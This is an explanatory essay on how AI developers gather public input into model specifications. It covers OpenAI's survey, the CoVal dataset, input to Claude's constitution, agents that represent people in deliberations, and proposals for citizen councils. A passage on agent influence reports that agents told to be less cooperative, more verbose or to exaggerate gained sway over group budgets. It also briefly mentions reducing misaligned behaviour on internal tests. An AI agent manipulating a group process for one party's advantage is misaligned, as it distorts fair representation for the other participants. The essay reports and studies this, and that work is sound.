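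OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested new wording, and the company kept suggestions that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals but didn't check the final versions with the participants.

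According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support, because of the risk of mass manipulation. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, which participants supported.

OpenAI explains that participants judged answers one prompt at a time, without considering risks such as large-scale political persuasion. This is a good reason not to treat their rankings as their opinion of the policy, but it is also a weakness of the survey, since OpenAI could have described the risk and asked them again.

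OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the survey with several improvements to the September 2025 version, including clearer language about staying within safety limits and seeking the truth. The notes on the October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 updates don't mention the survey. Those updates mostly dealt with mental health, teenagers and false premises.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) also records participants' reasons as numbers. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. To score an answer, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, then add up the results for the criteria the answer meets.

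If sixteen people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it adds 5 × 2 = 10 to the score. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 also adds 10, because nobody else saw it. The formula therefore gives a lot of weight to people who write their own criteria and rate them highly. Criteria can also conflict. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted the answer to leave out religious commentary and another wanted it to include the Islamic context.

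A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants. They tested both versions with 982 people, including some new participants, who ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. A given person preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the group's average ranking on about 75% of pairs.

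### Input to Claude's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document about the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. The document acknowledges feedback from the authors' colleagues and external reviewers. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions the company has since held with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes these discussions will inform the constitution, and plans to talk to lawyers, psychologists and civic institutions too.

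Anthropic consulted chosen experts, so there are no votes to combine. Such discussions can produce ideas that a survey wouldn't. After one session about how mentors help people keep to their values, Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Misaligned behaviour became markedly less common on several internal tests, though the company hasn't separated the effect of the reminder from that of pausing. But these discussions can't show how many people would endorse Claude's constitution, or who would object to it.

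### Sending an agent to the meeting

Few people have time to discuss every question about AI, but an AI agent could interview someone once and then speak for them in many discussions. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) launched and studied a public website of the same name that works this way. Each user's agent keeps notes on the user's views, joins discussions on its own, writes an opinion and ranks possible group statements. The site then uses the Schulze method to choose the winning statement from the agents' rankings.

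The agents tended to write similar opinions. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. Only 33 opinions came from these interviews, however. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own views fill in for missing information about the user.

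Users can correct their agent's notes, but only 8 of 91 ever did. The others may have been satisfied or may not have looked. A correction changes the agent's future opinions but not its past ones.

Low and colleagues also found that statements the agents recognised as their own tended to be vague. Two language models rated how easily someone could act on the site's winning statements, giving them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5. They gave 3.9 and 2.9 to statements written by a single model instructed to be specific. The judges disagreed about whether those specific statements represented the agents' views, so it is unclear how much, if at all, being specific made them less representative.

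A larger experiment in November 2026 asked people what they thought of being represented in this way. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, recruited Americans with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of the 746 who passed an attention check. Each took part in three ways of dividing a budget between four priorities, such as consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance:

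- Taking part directly: the person joined a written discussion with four AI agents, each playing a made-up member of the public.
- Being represented: an agent interviewed the person and then took their place in the discussion.
- A single AI: one model interviewed the person and wrote the budget by itself, also using four invented interviews.

In the first two, a separate AI system drafted the budget and revised it as the discussion went on. Everyone tried all three, in random order and on different topics. When participants compared the three at the end, their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented and 6.1 for the single AI.

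Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure depends on the measure. These are the advantages over the single AI, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Being represented | Taking part directly | Share of the gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
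| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

People were more satisfied on every measure when they took part themselves than when an AI agent represented them. The difference in fairness was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, so inaccurate representation didn't explain their lower satisfaction. Some felt they had no control after the interview, and one said the agent had been "steamrolled". Others found it hard to keep up with the AI agents when taking part directly.

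People's preferred budgets also changed slightly more when they took part themselves, by 15.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.9 when an agent went instead. If discussion is partly meant to help people form better preferences, sending an agent loses some of that benefit, although a change of mind isn't always an improvement.

The experiment didn't compare agents with a discussion among people. Participants were evenly split when Anthis and colleagues asked which of the two they would prefer. No real money depended on the budgets.

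### Telling an agent to talk more

Before involving people, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions between agents that represented simulated people. They measured influence by how closely the group's final budget matched the one the represented person wanted. If Ana wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities and the group gives each 25, the differences add up to 40 points. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a match of 80.

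Agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later in each round. Giving the desired budget in numbers also helped. Telling the agent to exaggerate those numbers helped less than telling it to state them accurately, whereas exaggeration increases influence when a council simply adds up reports. Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no detectable difference. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least.

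The researchers repeated the experiment with five of Google's Gemini models. On average, a person's preferred budget had a match score of 75.0 points with their own group's result and 68.8 with the results of groups they weren't in, so being represented by an agent added about 6.2 points. Each extra 10 words per message added 0.36 points, so going from 5 words to 100 would add about 3.4 points, more than half the gain from being represented.

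Someone with detailed views may have good reason to want a talkative agent. But if people can gain influence through the instructions they give their agents, those who know this have an advantage over those who don't. Most of the human participants (80%) were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting the number of turns each agent gets, but they haven't tested this. A limit wouldn't equalise the models, so a resident who could afford a better one might still get more of the budget.

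In an earlier version of the task, agents wrote rules for governing groups of AI agents instead of dividing money. They agreed almost immediately, and 916 of 1,000 sets of rules required human approval for some kinds of action. The researchers switched to budgets because dividing money forced the agents to disagree. Easy agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence that the people they represent would agree.

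### Who is the public?

These projects surveyed very different groups and called them all the public. In *Who is the public?* (2026), the computer scientist Jessica Dai distinguishes several groups that the word could mean. One is people who use AI. Their conversations and complaints show what happens in ordinary use, but leave out people who are affected by a system without using it, such as copyright holders who object to what a chatbot writes.

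Researchers also recruit people for surveys and can ask them anything, but Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. Quotas for age and sex don't correct for whatever makes someone willing to answer questions for that pay. OpenAI also required its participants to read English, even though they could write their explanations in other languages.

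A developer could instead let anybody report a problem. This would catch harms that no researcher had thought to ask about, but the people who report would be self-selected, like the visitors to the Moral Machine, because they are the ones who know how to report and are willing to make the effort.

The answers can depend on which group is asked. At a workshop Dai organised, the computer scientist Emma Pierson showed polls in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company that consults its own customers will therefore hear more favourable views than one that consults the general public. Theories about who ought to count don't settle which group a company should consult on a particular question, such as a chatbot's tone of voice or its effect on elections.

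Citizens' assemblies try to get a better answer by recruiting a cross-section of people and giving them time to learn. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on chatbots with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities in all four countries thought chatbots should be able to use a person's past conversations to improve their answers, as long as people knew about it. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) says the programme has since grown to include other companies, and lists newer public efforts such as the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and Utah's Common Ground Panels. Rose, who worked on the forums at Meta, wants the public to set priorities and experts to work out how to meet them.

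### Does anyone have to listen?

That division of labour leaves the experts, or their employers, free to decide what the public meant. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that many changes have come from public feedback, but that staff from across the company approve the final text. OpenAI also said in its report on the survey that public input was less likely to change the rules with the most authority over its models, which users can't override.

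Companies have some reason to keep control, because they are responsible for harm their models do and survey participants may not know about the risks. A binding vote could also make a bad rule hard to change. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that it is much too early for Anthropic to make its constitution difficult to amend, because circumstances will change quickly and public debate has barely begun. But a company that can ignore any result could consult people mainly to look responsive, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was doing this.

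Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes giving the public some power without imposing a legal duty on companies. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after three months of training. It would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test how models trained on each behaved, and could reconvene the council if AI capabilities changed. A company's model would have to follow one of the three constitutions to qualify for federal contracts.

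Choosing three constitutions leaves more room for disagreement than choosing one, but the council would still need a voting rule. If each member voted for three constitutions and the three with the most votes won, a bloc of 51 members could choose all three. A council of 100 would also leave some people unrepresented. If members were selected purely at random, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have no member 37% of the time.

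Frazier would let companies give up federal contracts and train their models as they liked, but expects few to do so. He also expects large firms and non-profits to prefer models that meet the government's standard. If these organizations didn't, a company could sell one model to the government and a different one to everybody else, and most AI users, including everyone outside the United States, would be no better represented than before.
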